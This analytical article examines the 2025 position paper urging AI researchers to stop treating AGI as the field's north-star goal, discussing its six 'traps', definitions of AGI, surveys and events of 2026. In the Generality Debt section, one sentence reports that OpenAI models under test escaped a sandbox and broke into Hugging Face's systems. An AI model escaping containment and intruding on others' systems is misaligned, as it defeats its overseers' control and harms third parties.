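# "Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research": the 2025 position paper, its argument and the replies

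## The paper, its origins and its central argument

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Some of the largest AI companies say they aim to build it, and investors and politicians often treat it as the purpose of AI research. In *Position: Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), Borhane Blili-Hamelin, Christopher Graziul and colleagues argue that this aim makes it harder for researchers to choose worthwhile goals. A "north-star goal" is a single, distant aim that guides a whole field. Their argument does not depend on AGI being impossible or far away.

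The authors posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv on February 6, 2025, and last revised it on July 7. It then appeared in volume 267 of the *Proceedings of Machine Learning Research*, which contains the papers from that July's International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences. Three of the sixteen authors, Blili-Hamelin, Leif Hancox-Li and Andrew Smart, had already written a paper on AGI together. The other thirteen are Shiri Dori-Hacohen, El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi, Avijit Ghosh, Christopher Graziul, Hananel Hazan, Katherine Heller, Jacob Metcalf, Margaret Mitchell, Fabricio Murai, Talia Ringer, Eryk Salvaggio, Todd Snider and Mariame Tighanimine.

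ICML defines a position paper as an argument about what should be done, whereas a research paper reports advances already made. Reviewers on the research track look for original work and novel results, while those on the position track mainly consider whether the argument is compelling. Acceptance as a position paper therefore means that reviewers found the argument strong and interesting, and is only weak evidence that its factual premises are true.

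### Origins

The project began in the spring of 2023, when Ringer proposed that a large group of people think about AGI together and write a critical position paper. Blili-Hamelin described this to Justin Hendrix, the editor of the nonprofit outlet Tech Policy Press, in the interview *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?* (2025). Blili-Hamelin had not been much interested in AGI before Ringer's proposal. He and Hancox-Li had been comparing criticisms of human intelligence research with criticisms of AI evaluation, and were surprised to find that both groups of critics had reached the same conclusions about what goes wrong when researchers try to measure an ability.

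That comparison contributed to an earlier paper on which the 2025 argument builds, *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024). It starts from the observation that intelligence is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. To call a behavior intelligent is partly to classify it and partly to approve of it. People who disagree about what is worth approving will therefore disagree about what counts as intelligent, and about what counts as AGI.

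The three authors then sort definitions of AGI by their assumptions. Some definitions require a system to act in the physical world, such as Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's proposal that a machine should be able to enter an average American home and make a cup of coffee. Others leave out physical tasks. Most treat intelligence as a property of an individual person or system, while the philosopher Nick Bostrom also counts the combined problem-solving capacity of groups, up to all of humanity. Many equate intelligence with skill at achieving whatever goals an agent has, which leaves out the ability to judge which goals are worth having. None of these assumptions follows from the facts alone, and each favors a different kind of research.

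*Unsocial Intelligence* is milder than its successor. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart regard the variety of AGI definitions as natural, and they warn that skeptics risk treating AGI as more uniform than it is. A version of that warning could apply to the 2025 paper. It attributes a common set of harms to "AGI discourse", meaning the definitions, claims, plans and publicity that present AGI as the purpose of AI research, even though the same authors had shown how much those definitions differ. They could reply that the harms come from the shared label, which lets people with incompatible aims talk as if they had the same one.

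The sixteen authors do not agree on everything, and the paper is more cautious than some of their individual statements. Blili-Hamelin told Hendrix that he was surprised by how many accounts of AGI he found "incredibly thoughtful", and that he did not think a focus on the concept made work unrigorous or unimportant. In the same conversation, Salvaggio, an artist and researcher, called AGI a way of organizing society and compared belief in it to a form of faith. Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, described it as a narrative that lets powerful people advance the technology they already want. Salvaggio (2025) retold the argument for policymakers in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, where he separated his own opinions from the paper's "more carefully described consensus view".

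### What "AGI" means, and to whom

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart take the phrase "north-star goal" from "Levels of AGI", a 2023 paper by researchers at Google DeepMind who would rather define AGI better than abandon the term. They trace the goal of human-level machine intelligence back at least to the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth conference, which helped to found the field of AI. Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article on future technology. In 2002 Shane Legg suggested it to Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, who needed a title for a book on AI with broad abilities, and it spread further through a series of AGI conferences.

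Blili-Hamelin and colleagues decline to define AGI themselves, since the definition is what people dispute. They collect about twenty accounts of AGI and related ideas in an appendix instead. Four of them show how far apart the accounts lie:

- OpenAI's charter of 2018 defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The standard is performance, and the market decides which work matters.
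- François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine reasoning, defines it as a system that can efficiently acquire new skills and solve problems for which nobody designed or trained it. The standard is learning.
- Christopher Summerfield, in a 2023 book on natural and artificial intelligence, holds that intelligence takes many forms, which depend on an animal's body, surroundings and social life. He concludes that AI should think in ways that make sense to people, because its purpose is to help them.
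- Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist and early critic of the field, wrote in 1976 that intelligence is meaningless without a frame of reference. On his view, the question of whether machines may surpass people in general intelligence is badly posed.

The same machine could count as AGI under one of these accounts but not another. A program that did most office jobs well, but only after enormous training on each, could meet OpenAI's definition and fail Chollet's. One that mastered unfamiliar puzzles from a few examples but could not do a job might meet Chollet's and fail OpenAI's. Weizenbaum would reject the comparison. A laboratory that says it is "closer to AGI" therefore conveys little unless it specifies which account it means.

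The authors list Weizenbaum because they think a survey of definitions should include people who reject its premise. They point out that Weizenbaum, a critic of AI, and Summerfield, who builds it, agree that intelligence depends on context.

### The argument

Put as a sequence of premises, the argument runs as follows.

1. The AI research field treats AGI as its north-star goal.
2. Six obstacles, which the authors call traps, already make it hard for the field to set good goals.
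3. AGI discourse makes each of these obstacles worse.
4. Better definitions and accounts of AGI would not go far enough to fix this.
5. The field should therefore stop treating AGI as its north-star goal.

The first of the six traps, Illusion of Consensus, is that a shared term hides disagreement about goals. In Supercharging Bad Science, vague concepts and poor procedures weaken research. Presuming Value-Neutrality means presenting political or ethical choices as technical ones. In Goal Lottery, incentives or luck decide which goals win. Generality Debt means using the promise of flexible tools as a reason to postpone decisions. In Normalized Exclusion, the field leaves affected communities and other disciplines out of goal setting.

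The conclusion also depends on an assumption that is not stated in the list: that having AGI as a common goal does the field more harm than good. A shared goal can attract money and talent and give scattered projects a direction, but the authors do not estimate those benefits. They do not oppose all unifying goals, and allow that a crisis like climate change may call for strong consensus. Since they object to this particular goal, they need to show that AGI is a worse choice than the alternatives, and showing that it does harm is only part of that.

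Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also limit their premise about better definitions. They concede that they cannot rule out an account of AGI that keeps the goal and avoids the traps, and claim only that their own recommendations are more likely to succeed.

### Worsening a problem and causing it

The third premise is that pursuing AGI makes existing problems in AI research worse. Discussing the trap about bad science with Hendrix, Blili-Hamelin said that every problem he and his colleagues highlight there "exists independently of AGI". Researchers across the field set vague goals and confuse exploring an idea with testing it. AGI makes this "much worse", he said, "through the vagueness of the language". The same is true of the other five traps. In their conference slides, they write that the pursuit of AGI "catalyzes known issues".

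Because the claim is comparative, a critic cannot refute it by finding sloppy benchmarks or excluded communities in AI research that never mentions AGI. But a comparative claim is also harder to prove. An example of bad AGI research does not establish it, because bad research would exist anyway. The argument needs evidence of a difference between AI research guided by AGI and AI research that is not. One could look for such a difference by matching papers that invoke AGI with similar papers that do not, and checking how often each group states a testable hypothesis.

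"Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research" does not measure how much talk of AGI aggravates the traps it describes. It supports its claims with citations, mostly to work on the underlying problems, and with illustrative cases, such as a press report that OpenAI and Microsoft had privately agreed to define AGI by the profits it earns. This is normal for a position paper, and the cases make it plausible that AGI talk aggravates the traps. But they don't show how large the effect is, and the strength of the recommendation depends on that, because dropping AGI will do little good if it adds only a little to problems that are everywhere.

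An obvious reply to Blili-Hamelin's explanation is that if vagueness causes the harm, a precise definition should remove it. The argument therefore depends heavily on the claim that better definitions would not be enough.

### Whose goal is AGI?

The evidence that AGI is the field's north star comes mostly from companies, whose statements don't show what researchers in general are trying to do. OpenAI wrote AGI into its charter, and DeepMind described building it as a long-term aim. In January 2025, at the White House launch of the Stargate data-center project, Masayoshi Son, the head of the investment company SoftBank, told President Trump to expect AGI within his term.

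The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scholarly society, asked its community about the future of the field and received 475 responses (AAAI, 2025). In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) quote the survey's finding that 77% gave priority to "designing AI systems with an acceptable risk-benefit profile" and 23% to "the direct pursuit of AGI". Of the respondents, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research; about 20% were students, and 53% came from North America.

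Salvaggio cites the 77% as a sign that most experts agree with him that AGI distracts from better goals. But if three in four researchers put something else ahead of pursuing AGI, then AGI is not their north star, and the argument's first premise misdescribes what most of them want.

The 77% figure is limited evidence either way. The two options do not exclude each other, since a person can want AGI and also want its risks to be acceptable. Respondents also chose which topics to answer, with 55% taking the questions on reasoning and 31% those on robots and other embodied AI. AAAI warns of self-selection in the embodied AI responses. If the AGI questions worked the same way, the 77% is a share of a smaller and more interested group than the full 475. The respondents were not hostile to the technology. The Decoder reported in *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving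 AGI* that 70% opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms are in place, while 82% wanted AGI to be under public control if private companies build it.

A larger survey suggests a similar gap between researchers and the people who speak for the field. In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London invited 99,516 people who had published AI papers and analyzed 4,260 responses, 77% of them from people at universities or research organizations. According to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025), 51% agreed that AI research will inevitably lead to AGI and 24% disagreed. Researchers can expect AGI without aiming for it, so this does not show how many treat it as a goal. But the team concluded that "a few powerful people" were drowning out a wide range of views. Both surveys predate most of the advances of 2025 and 2026, which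 may have changed some minds.

The first premise can be defended if "the field treats AGI as its goal" means that AGI determines where money, computing power and attention go, whatever most researchers would prefer. The AAAI answers offer some support for this reading. Gizmodo reported in *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* that 90% of respondents to one set of questions thought the gap between public perception and reality was hindering research, and that 74% of that group said hype drives the field's directions. Hype about AI covers more than AGI, but the answers are consistent with a few companies setting a direction that many researchers follow without having chosen it. Blili-Hamelin similarly told Hendrix that a company with AGI in its charter is "an exception", and that for most people in AI the goal works informally, through habits and shared stories.

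On this evidence, AGI is the declared goal of a few companies with enough resources to pull others along, but probably not the goal of most researchers. The authors wrote the paper for researchers, most of whom may have no such goal to give up, and not for the executives who do. The authors can still ask researchers to stop lending the goal credibility. Blili-Hamelin said the research community has a special responsibility to distinguish hype from reality, and would be "falling asleep at the wheel" if it could not.

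## Three traps about meaning and evidence: Illusion of Consensus, Supercharging Bad Science, Generality Debt

Three of the six traps concern what "AGI" means and what would count as evidence for it. They overlap, as Blili-Hamelin and colleagues acknowledge, because the term's vagueness contributes to all of them.

### Illusion of Consensus

People fall into the Illusion of Consensus when they use a shared term in a way that suggests agreement about goals where none exists. Journalists, companies and researchers all use "AGI", so the term sounds familiar, and listeners assume its meaning is settled and see no reason to ask which goal the speaker has in mind. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues write that the "vast majority" of references to AGI fall into this trap by repeating claims about it uncritically, though they support this with examples rather than a count.

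Mitchell told Hendrix that she once worked at a company that made assistive technology, where the goal was to help people rather than to build AGI. Working out what such a product is good for takes its own kind of analysis. In her view, researchers neglect that analysis when everyone follows the same path.

Disagreement about a concept can be useful. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite a 2016 paper by Deirdre Mulligan and others, who call privacy an "essentially contested concept" and argue that continuing disputes about its meaning let it adapt as technology and society change. People also disagree about fairness, and some mathematical definitions of a fair algorithm conflict. If one group of borrowers defaults more often than another, a credit score generally cannot both indicate the same risk in each group and lead lenders to reject good borrowers at the same rate in each. Choosing between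 these definitions means deciding whose losses matter more. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to treat disputes about AGI the same way, as signs that people hold conflicting values.

But researchers kept fairness as a goal after finding that people disagreed about it, and many began to state which definition they were using. AGI researchers could do the same. The paper concedes in a footnote that some already avoid the trap, citing "Levels of AGI", from Google DeepMind, which called for the disagreements to be investigated. One answer is that a fairness researcher usually has a particular decision in mind, such as whether to grant a loan, and so has to choose a definition, while a laboratory can pursue "AGI" for years without choosing one. That is a good reason to demand a definition, but a weaker reason to abandon the goal.

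OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived". Neither man specified a definition, test or threshold, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

Brockman was open about the lack of a definition. Before the launch, he told Stratechery that OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognize as AGI, but that it had not turned out that way (*An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*). At the launch briefing, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (quoted in Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, 2026). He left users to decide whether Astra qualified (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra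 debuts*, 2026).

Huang had accepted a definition in March, when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him whether AI could start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion (Fortune, 2026). Huang answered that AGI had already been achieved. His September post did not mention that standard, as Roytburg (2026) noted in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. On an earnings call shortly before, he had called the AGI milestone senseless, according to TechSpot.

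These announcements support the claim that people use the word without a shared meaning. They fit the idea of an *illusion* of consensus less well, because the disagreement was public within days. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", as quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales said he would eat his hat if Astra did not fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. In the same article, Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney asked why economic value should define general intelligence. An illusion of consensus should suppress questions about values like hers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing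 term". The trap is probably more dangerous where nobody challenges the word, as in a funding pitch or the first paragraph of a technical paper.

Mitchell had told Hendrix in March 2025 that people would declare AGI achieved, if only because of the money already spent on it, and that organizations would do so in the near future and try to profit from it. Eighteen months later the declarations came from OpenAI's president, Brockman, as the company prepared to sell shares to the public, and from the head of its chip supplier. Her prediction was not quite right, because Brockman was giving a personal opinion rather than speaking for OpenAI. When reporters asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that no contract depended on the term any longer.

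The accuracy of Mitchell's prediction is weak evidence for her explanation that money drives the declarations. Someone who expected the technology to succeed would also have predicted them, and Astra is far more capable than any model that existed when she spoke. Her explanation would have more support if executives had made the declarations without such progress.

Some defenders of the term draw the opposite lesson from the disputes over it. People driving to Chicago can agree on the direction when they are a thousand miles away, then start arguing about whether the suburbs count and which street they meant as they get close. They argue because they are near, not because "Chicago" was a meaningless destination. On this view, we should expect disputes about whether Astra is AGI if people have followed a sensible course and have almost arrived.

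This is a good answer to skeptics who think "AGI" never meant anything. But Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make a different complaint, that people pursuing AGI had different goals from the start. Building a machine that learns efficiently and building one that does most paid work could still take research in the same direction, if progress towards one usually brings progress towards the other. The broad gains of 2026 suggest that it often does. Even so, the field is now close enough to these goals that it needs more specific ones than AGI.

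### Supercharging Bad Science

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe three existing problems in AI research that they think the pursuit of AGI makes worse.

One is underspecification, leaving a goal or concept so loose that no result could clearly count for or against it. A loose concept also makes it hard to tell whether a measurement captures the right thing. The authors call this external validity, although many methodologists would call it construct validity and use "external validity" for whether a result holds outside the study. Their standard example is the debate over whether "language understanding" benchmarks measure language understanding. They also criticize a 2022 paper by Nanyi Fei and colleagues, who presented their model as a step towards AGI. Fei's team took the model's ability to link specific objects with a more general visual context as evidence of "imagination", a word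 for a human faculty, without establishing that the model had anything corresponding to it.

Another problem is confusion between science and engineering. Salvaggio illustrated the difference to Hendrix with the work of Diana Forsythe, an anthropologist who studied the builders of expert systems, an earlier form of AI, in the 1990s. She found that their guiding question was "Does it work?" That is a reasonable question for an engineer, but a scientist would also ask whether the system works for the reasons its builders expected. According to critics whom Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite, a typical machine-learning paper reports an accuracy score for a new tool without stating what hypothesis the score tests or what result would have counted as a failure. Readers can then take the score as support for almost any theory about how the tool works.

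The last problem is presenting exploratory research as confirmatory. Exploratory work looks for patterns in an area that researchers do not yet understand, while confirmatory work tests a hypothesis stated beforehand. Moritz Herrmann and colleagues, whom the paper cites, argue that most experimental machine-learning research is exploratory but is presented as confirmatory, with experiments designed to show that the proposed method is an improvement. If a team tries twenty comparisons and reports only the one that favors its model, the result looks much stronger than it is. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that AGI makes this problem worse because readers cannot easily tell what a claim about AGI means.

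An invented example shows what it would take to avoid these problems. Suppose that a laboratory calls its new model "progress towards AGI". Almost any improvement on any task would fit that description. To test it, the researchers must first choose an account of AGI. They might take OpenAI's, which concerns economically valuable work, and narrow it to office work. Before collecting any data, they would then write down:

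- **Hypothesis:** experienced office managers will accept the new model's work more often than its predecessor's, on tasks drawn at random from real jobs and absent from both models' training. The managers do not know which model did the work.
- **Null hypothesis:** the managers will accept the two models' work equally often.
- **Smallest effect that matters:** a gain of 10 percentage points, because a smaller one would not change how an office uses the model.

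If the managers judge 400 tasks from each model and accept 50% of the old model's work and 62% of the new one's, the gain is 12 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 19. The researchers can reject the null hypothesis, but they cannot yet conclude that the gain is large enough to matter, since the data are also compatible with a gain of 6 points. If they notice afterwards that most of the improvement came from spreadsheets, that finding is exploratory, and they need fresh tasks to confirm it.

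TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* pointed out that the Astra launch did not include results from OpenAI's own benchmark for economic work. Those results would have been more relevant to the charter's definition of AGI than mathematics scores are.

Other people have proposed ways to make claims about AGI testable. Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, listed ten very different tasks, including writing an Oscar-caliber screenplay and mastering a new video game within hours. According to the AGI Society, they would accept success on eight as strong evidence of generality. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, looks for signs of AGI in interest rates. He told Roytburg that each percentage point of extra economic growth should add about a point to real interest rates, so investors who expected AI to bring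 growth of 10% would push rates towards that level. Rates had risen by three or four points since 2021, which he attributed partly to spending on data centers, but Astra's release added little. Halperin's test measures investors' expectations rather than AI's abilities, and few people could write a screenplay of that standard. Despite these limits, both proposals offer a test that can be failed, which the phrase "the AGI era" does not.

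The office-work hypothesis does not contain the word "AGI", and a defender of the goal could say that it does not need to. Nobody tests "cure cancer" or "unify physics" in a single experiment either. A distant goal helps researchers choose questions, and only the individual studies have to be testable. On this view, the remedy for sloppy papers is better reviewers, and changing the goal would help little.

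That defense does not fully answer the position paper, which objects mainly to papers in which AGI is part of the claim itself, as it was for Fei's team. Doctors can also usually agree on whether a patient has cancer, so they can tell which studies bear on curing it. Researchers who disagree about what AGI is cannot tell which studies bear on achieving it. Still, the companies pursuing AGI publish many precise measurements. Johnson argued in Information Age that people move too quickly from Astra's performance on particular tests to talk of an AGI era. If so, the bad science is in the conclusions people draw from the scores, and stricter standards could correct it without changing the goal.

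### Generality Debt

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues use the term "Generality Debt" to mean that developers treat the flexibility of their tools as a reason to put off important technical and social decisions. The name comes from technical debt, a programming term for the extra work that shortcuts create later. A team that skips testing or documentation releases its software sooner, but later changes take longer. Similarly, a laboratory that calls its model "general" can put off deciding what the model is for, but the authors argue that the decision then takes more work.

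Mitchell described to Hendrix how this happens in training. Developers gather newspapers, blog posts, fan fiction about the band NSYNC, pictures of cats and much else, and call the result general. She compared the word "general" to a blanket thrown over many different things that nobody has examined. Because the developers have not worked out what the model learned from each, they cannot predict its behavior well.

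The authors list eight senses of "generality" in machine learning, which fall into four groups:

- **Range:** the variety of tasks a system can do; the variety of goals it can pursue; and whether it can learn any task or only perform many predefined ones.
- **Novelty:** whether it can handle tasks or data that were not available in training; and whether its performance surprises people.
- **Form:** the variety of data it can take in and produce, such as text and images; and whether it accepts problems stated in a general language.
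- **Inner workings:** whether it represents the world internally in a general way.

A system can be general in one sense and narrow in another. A translation program might handle a hundred languages and do nothing else. Surprise depends on the audience as much as on the system, so if generality is judged by surprise, a model could become less "general" merely because people got used to it.

Even a single sense of the term leaves some decisions to be made. Suppose two systems take the same ten tests. System A scores 60% on all ten, while System B scores 95% on six and 5% on the other four. Their averages are almost equal, at 60% and 59%.

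| Score needed to count as able to do a task | Tasks System A can do | Tasks System B can do | More general system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 6 | A |
| 90% | 0 | 6 | B |

The right threshold depends on the use. Someone who wants rough drafts on many subjects, and will check them all, may prefer A. On a job that requires three tasks in a row, all of them tasks B does well, B would succeed about 86% of the time and A about 22%, if errors on each task are independent. Calling either system "more general" without giving a threshold obscures this choice. The "Levels of AGI" framework partly addresses the problem by rating breadth and performance separately.

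Test results also depend on how much help a system receives. Halperin told Roytburg that he had asked GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model older than Astra, to move his iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours, so it would pass a test of the final result but not one of unsupervised work. According to the AGI Society, Astra scored 62.7% on a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles with the standard software set-up, and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests.

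The strongest evidence against the Generality Debt argument is what general-purpose models achieved in 2026. Astra can operate ordinary office software and helped solve long-open mathematical problems, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Axios reported that it helped improve a result on the gaps between prime numbers. In September, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which asks whether the equations that describe fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. According to the AGI Society's summary of OpenAI's account, a more capable internal model generated the proof, and Astra then formalized and verified it. Developers had left the uses of these models largely open, and users found valuable ones, so the approach was worthwhile even if it created a debt.

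Blili-Hamelin and colleagues could reply that a mathematical problem of this kind is about as specific as a goal can be. Mathematicians agree on the problem's statement before anyone attempts a proof, and a computer can check each step of a formalized proof, so judging whether it is correct doesn't require a definition of AGI.

The reply is right about how people recognize success in mathematics, and it supports the advice to set specific goals, but it does not explain where Astra's mathematical ability came from. OpenAI built Astra as a broadly capable model that could also help with precise mathematical problems. If developers had needed to settle every use in advance, they might never have built it. The results therefore count against the idea that leaving a tool's uses open is generally bad engineering. They give less support to AGI as a goal, since a company could build the same broad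 model because customers want one.

Some postponed decisions did cause problems later. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and broken into the systems of Hugging Face. Axios reported that OpenAI later slowed Astra's release to add safety testing, after determining that the model's hacking abilities could reach the "critical" level of its safety framework. Developers who make a model good at software in general also make it better at attacking software, and they must decide at some point who may use that ability. But a specialized programming model might have forced the same decision, so although these events show that generality has drawbacks, they don't show that pursuing AGI made them worse.

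## Three traps about values, incentives and participation: Presuming Value-Neutrality, Goal Lottery, Normalized Exclusion

The remaining traps concern how people choose goals for AI research. They may mistake a value judgment for a technical one, choose a goal because of money or luck, or leave out people with a stake in the result.

### Presuming Value-Neutrality

Researchers presume value-neutrality when they present a goal as purely technical although it depends on political, social or ethical judgments. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call such goals "value-laden". They object only to hiding the values. If engineers present their definition of intelligence as a scientific finding, people outside the field have no obvious standing to dispute it.

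The position paper cites a precedent in psychology. Many psychologists summarize human intelligence with *g*, a statistical factor that captures what scores on different mental tests have in common. Warne and Burningham argued in 2019 for a purely statistical definition because cultures define intelligence differently. But someone still has to choose the tests, and thereby decide which abilities matter.

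From AI, the authors cite a mathematical definition by Marcus Hutter and Shane Legg, who had suggested the name "AGI" five years earlier. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from the idea that intelligence is an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They turn it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

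- **π** is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and chooses the next action.
- **μ** is an environment, such as a game of chess. It sends the agent observations and rewards, which are numbers from 0 to 1.
- **E** is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
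- **K(μ)** is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen "reference machine", an idealized general-purpose computer.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so an environment of 13 bits counts one-eighth as much as one of 10 bits.
- **Υ(π)** is the agent's universal intelligence, the weighted sum of its expected rewards.

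The chess computer Deep Blue would score very low, because it excels at one complicated game and fails almost everywhere else. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, since no program can work out K for every environment.

Legg and Hutter list "objective" among the virtues of their definition of intelligence and write that it "does not depend on any subjective criteria". Yet one of the choices they made was to count success at any goal that an environment rewards. An environment that rewards an agent for deceiving people counts as much as one that rewards it for helping them, if the shortest programs that produce the two environments are equally long.

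Legg and Hutter also had to compare early rewards with late ones. In their example, one agent earns 0.9 in every cycle, while another explores for 80 cycles at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 each time. The first is ahead by 90 to 36 after 100 cycles, but the second overtakes it after 640. Which is better depends on how long one is willing to wait. Legg and Hutter set no general rule and let each environment's rewards determine how much speed matters. They also leave out the cost of computing, and reject definitions, such as Ray Kurzweil's, that include making good use of limited resources.

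The choice of reference machine can reverse a ranking. Suppose agents A and B do equally well everywhere except in a maze and a conversation. A earns 0.9 in the maze and 0.2 in the conversation, and B earns the reverse.

| Reference machine | Complexity of maze | Complexity of conversation | A's points from both | B's points from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 bits | 5 bits | 0.119 | 0.053 |
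| Second | 5 bits | 3 bits | 0.053 | 0.119 |

Legg and Hutter conceded that rankings can change in this way, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the reference machine is simple. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, later proved that the effect can be very large. For any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, some reference machine brings its score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Such a machine gives enormous weight to one environment, in which any departure from the agent's behavior earns zero reward forever. Leike and Hutter regard these machines as unnatural, but report that nobody has found a satisfactory way to identify a natural one.

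The weighting is also disputed. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, while the score depends almost entirely on the simpler ones. Legg and Hutter justify this weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their attempt to connect intelligence with good decisions but rejects that justification.

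The choice of reference machine looks like a convention rather than a value. Leike and Hutter call the resulting scores "entirely subjective", but they mean that the scores depend on an arbitrary choice, which need not be political or ethical. The treatment of rewards is closer to a value, because it gives credit for skill at any goal and none for judging which goals are worth having. Legg and Hutter could answer that horsepower also measures what an engine can do without implying where anyone should drive, which is a good defense of the formula as a measure. But a laboratory that made the score its aim would be making an ethical decision that more power to pursue any goal is worth having.

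No laboratory can train a model to maximize a number it cannot calculate, so the formula has probably done little to steer the field. Companies' definitions matter more. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) calls them "political instruments" because their wording affects what observers measure and which problems a company can put off. OpenAI's charter, however, is a poor example of hidden values. *Unsocial Intelligence*, by Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, describes the charter's definition, which refers to "economically valuable work", as perhaps the most explicit of all about the values behind it. The paper objects that money is a poor guide to what researchers should pursue.

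### Goal Lottery

In a Goal Lottery, a field adopts a goal because of luck, circumstances or incentives, even though the goal's scientific, engineering or social merits do not justify it. The name echoes the "hardware lottery", the computer scientist Sara Hooker's term for cases where a research idea succeeds because it suits the available machines.

Neural networks, the basis of today's AI, are her best-known case. They require enormous numbers of simple calculations, many of which can run at the same time. Ordinary processors were bad at this, but graphics chips, developed largely for video games, were good at it. The availability of these chips helped revive neural networks in the 2010s, after decades in which gatekeepers in the field had sidelined the approach and the industry had invested heavily in expert systems.

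This history supports only part of the argument. It concerns a method rather than a goal, and the method turned out to deserve its success. Even if AGI became popular through luck or money, it could still be a good goal. But its popularity is weak evidence that it is the best one, just as the low standing of neural networks in 1995 was weak evidence that they would fail.

The paper's main example of incentives at work is definitions based on economic value, of which OpenAI's is one of several. In 2005 the AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed measuring progress by the share of human jobs that machines could do acceptably. Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar suggested in 2023 that a capable AI should be able to turn $100,000 into $1 million within months. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, prefers the term "transformative AI". According to Fletcher and Khan, he would apply it once employers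 would unknowingly hire an AI for half of all jobs, weighted by pay.

Under Mann's weighting, a job that pays $200,000 counts ten times as much as one that pays $20,000, and unpaid care for a relative counts for nothing. Wages partly reflect how much a job helps people, but also how much the buyers can afford. Still, economic value is measurable, and people do pay for things they want. A laboratory that promised only to "benefit humanity" would be harder to hold to account. Economic measures are reasonable evidence of usefulness but shouldn't be the only evidence.

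The contract between OpenAI and Microsoft took the economic approach furthest. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces it to 2019, when Microsoft invested in OpenAI and OpenAI planned to license some "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology if OpenAI achieved AGI, so the companies needed a way to decide when OpenAI had done so. In December 2024 The Information reported that a 2023 agreement counted AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

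The profit threshold makes some sense as a condition for ending a license, because it ties the end of the deal to the investors' return, but it makes no sense as an account of intelligence, since a narrow product could be just as profitable. It is better evidence of how freely the companies used the word "AGI" than of what OpenAI's researchers were trying to build. But the clause gave both companies a financial interest in the word's meaning, because OpenAI could gain by declaring AGI early and Microsoft could gain by disputing the claim. Fletcher and Khan argue that such a threshold may reward delay and ambiguity even when the technology stays the same.

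The AGI clause appears to have ended. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI, and OpenAI said that it would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified one. In April 2026 they dropped that condition. OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments would continue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's license, no longer exclusive, runs through 2032. Willison concluded that the clause had ended, and Brockman's answer to reporters at the Astra launch confirmed it. The companies replaced a disputed concept with dates and a cap, which supports the paper's view that AGI is too vague to plan around.

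#### Benchmarks and the ARC tests

Researchers also have incentives to pursue the top score on a popular benchmark for its own sake, a practice called "SOTA-chasing" (for "state of the art"). A top score brings publicity and money even if the model saw similar questions in training or does worse in ordinary use.

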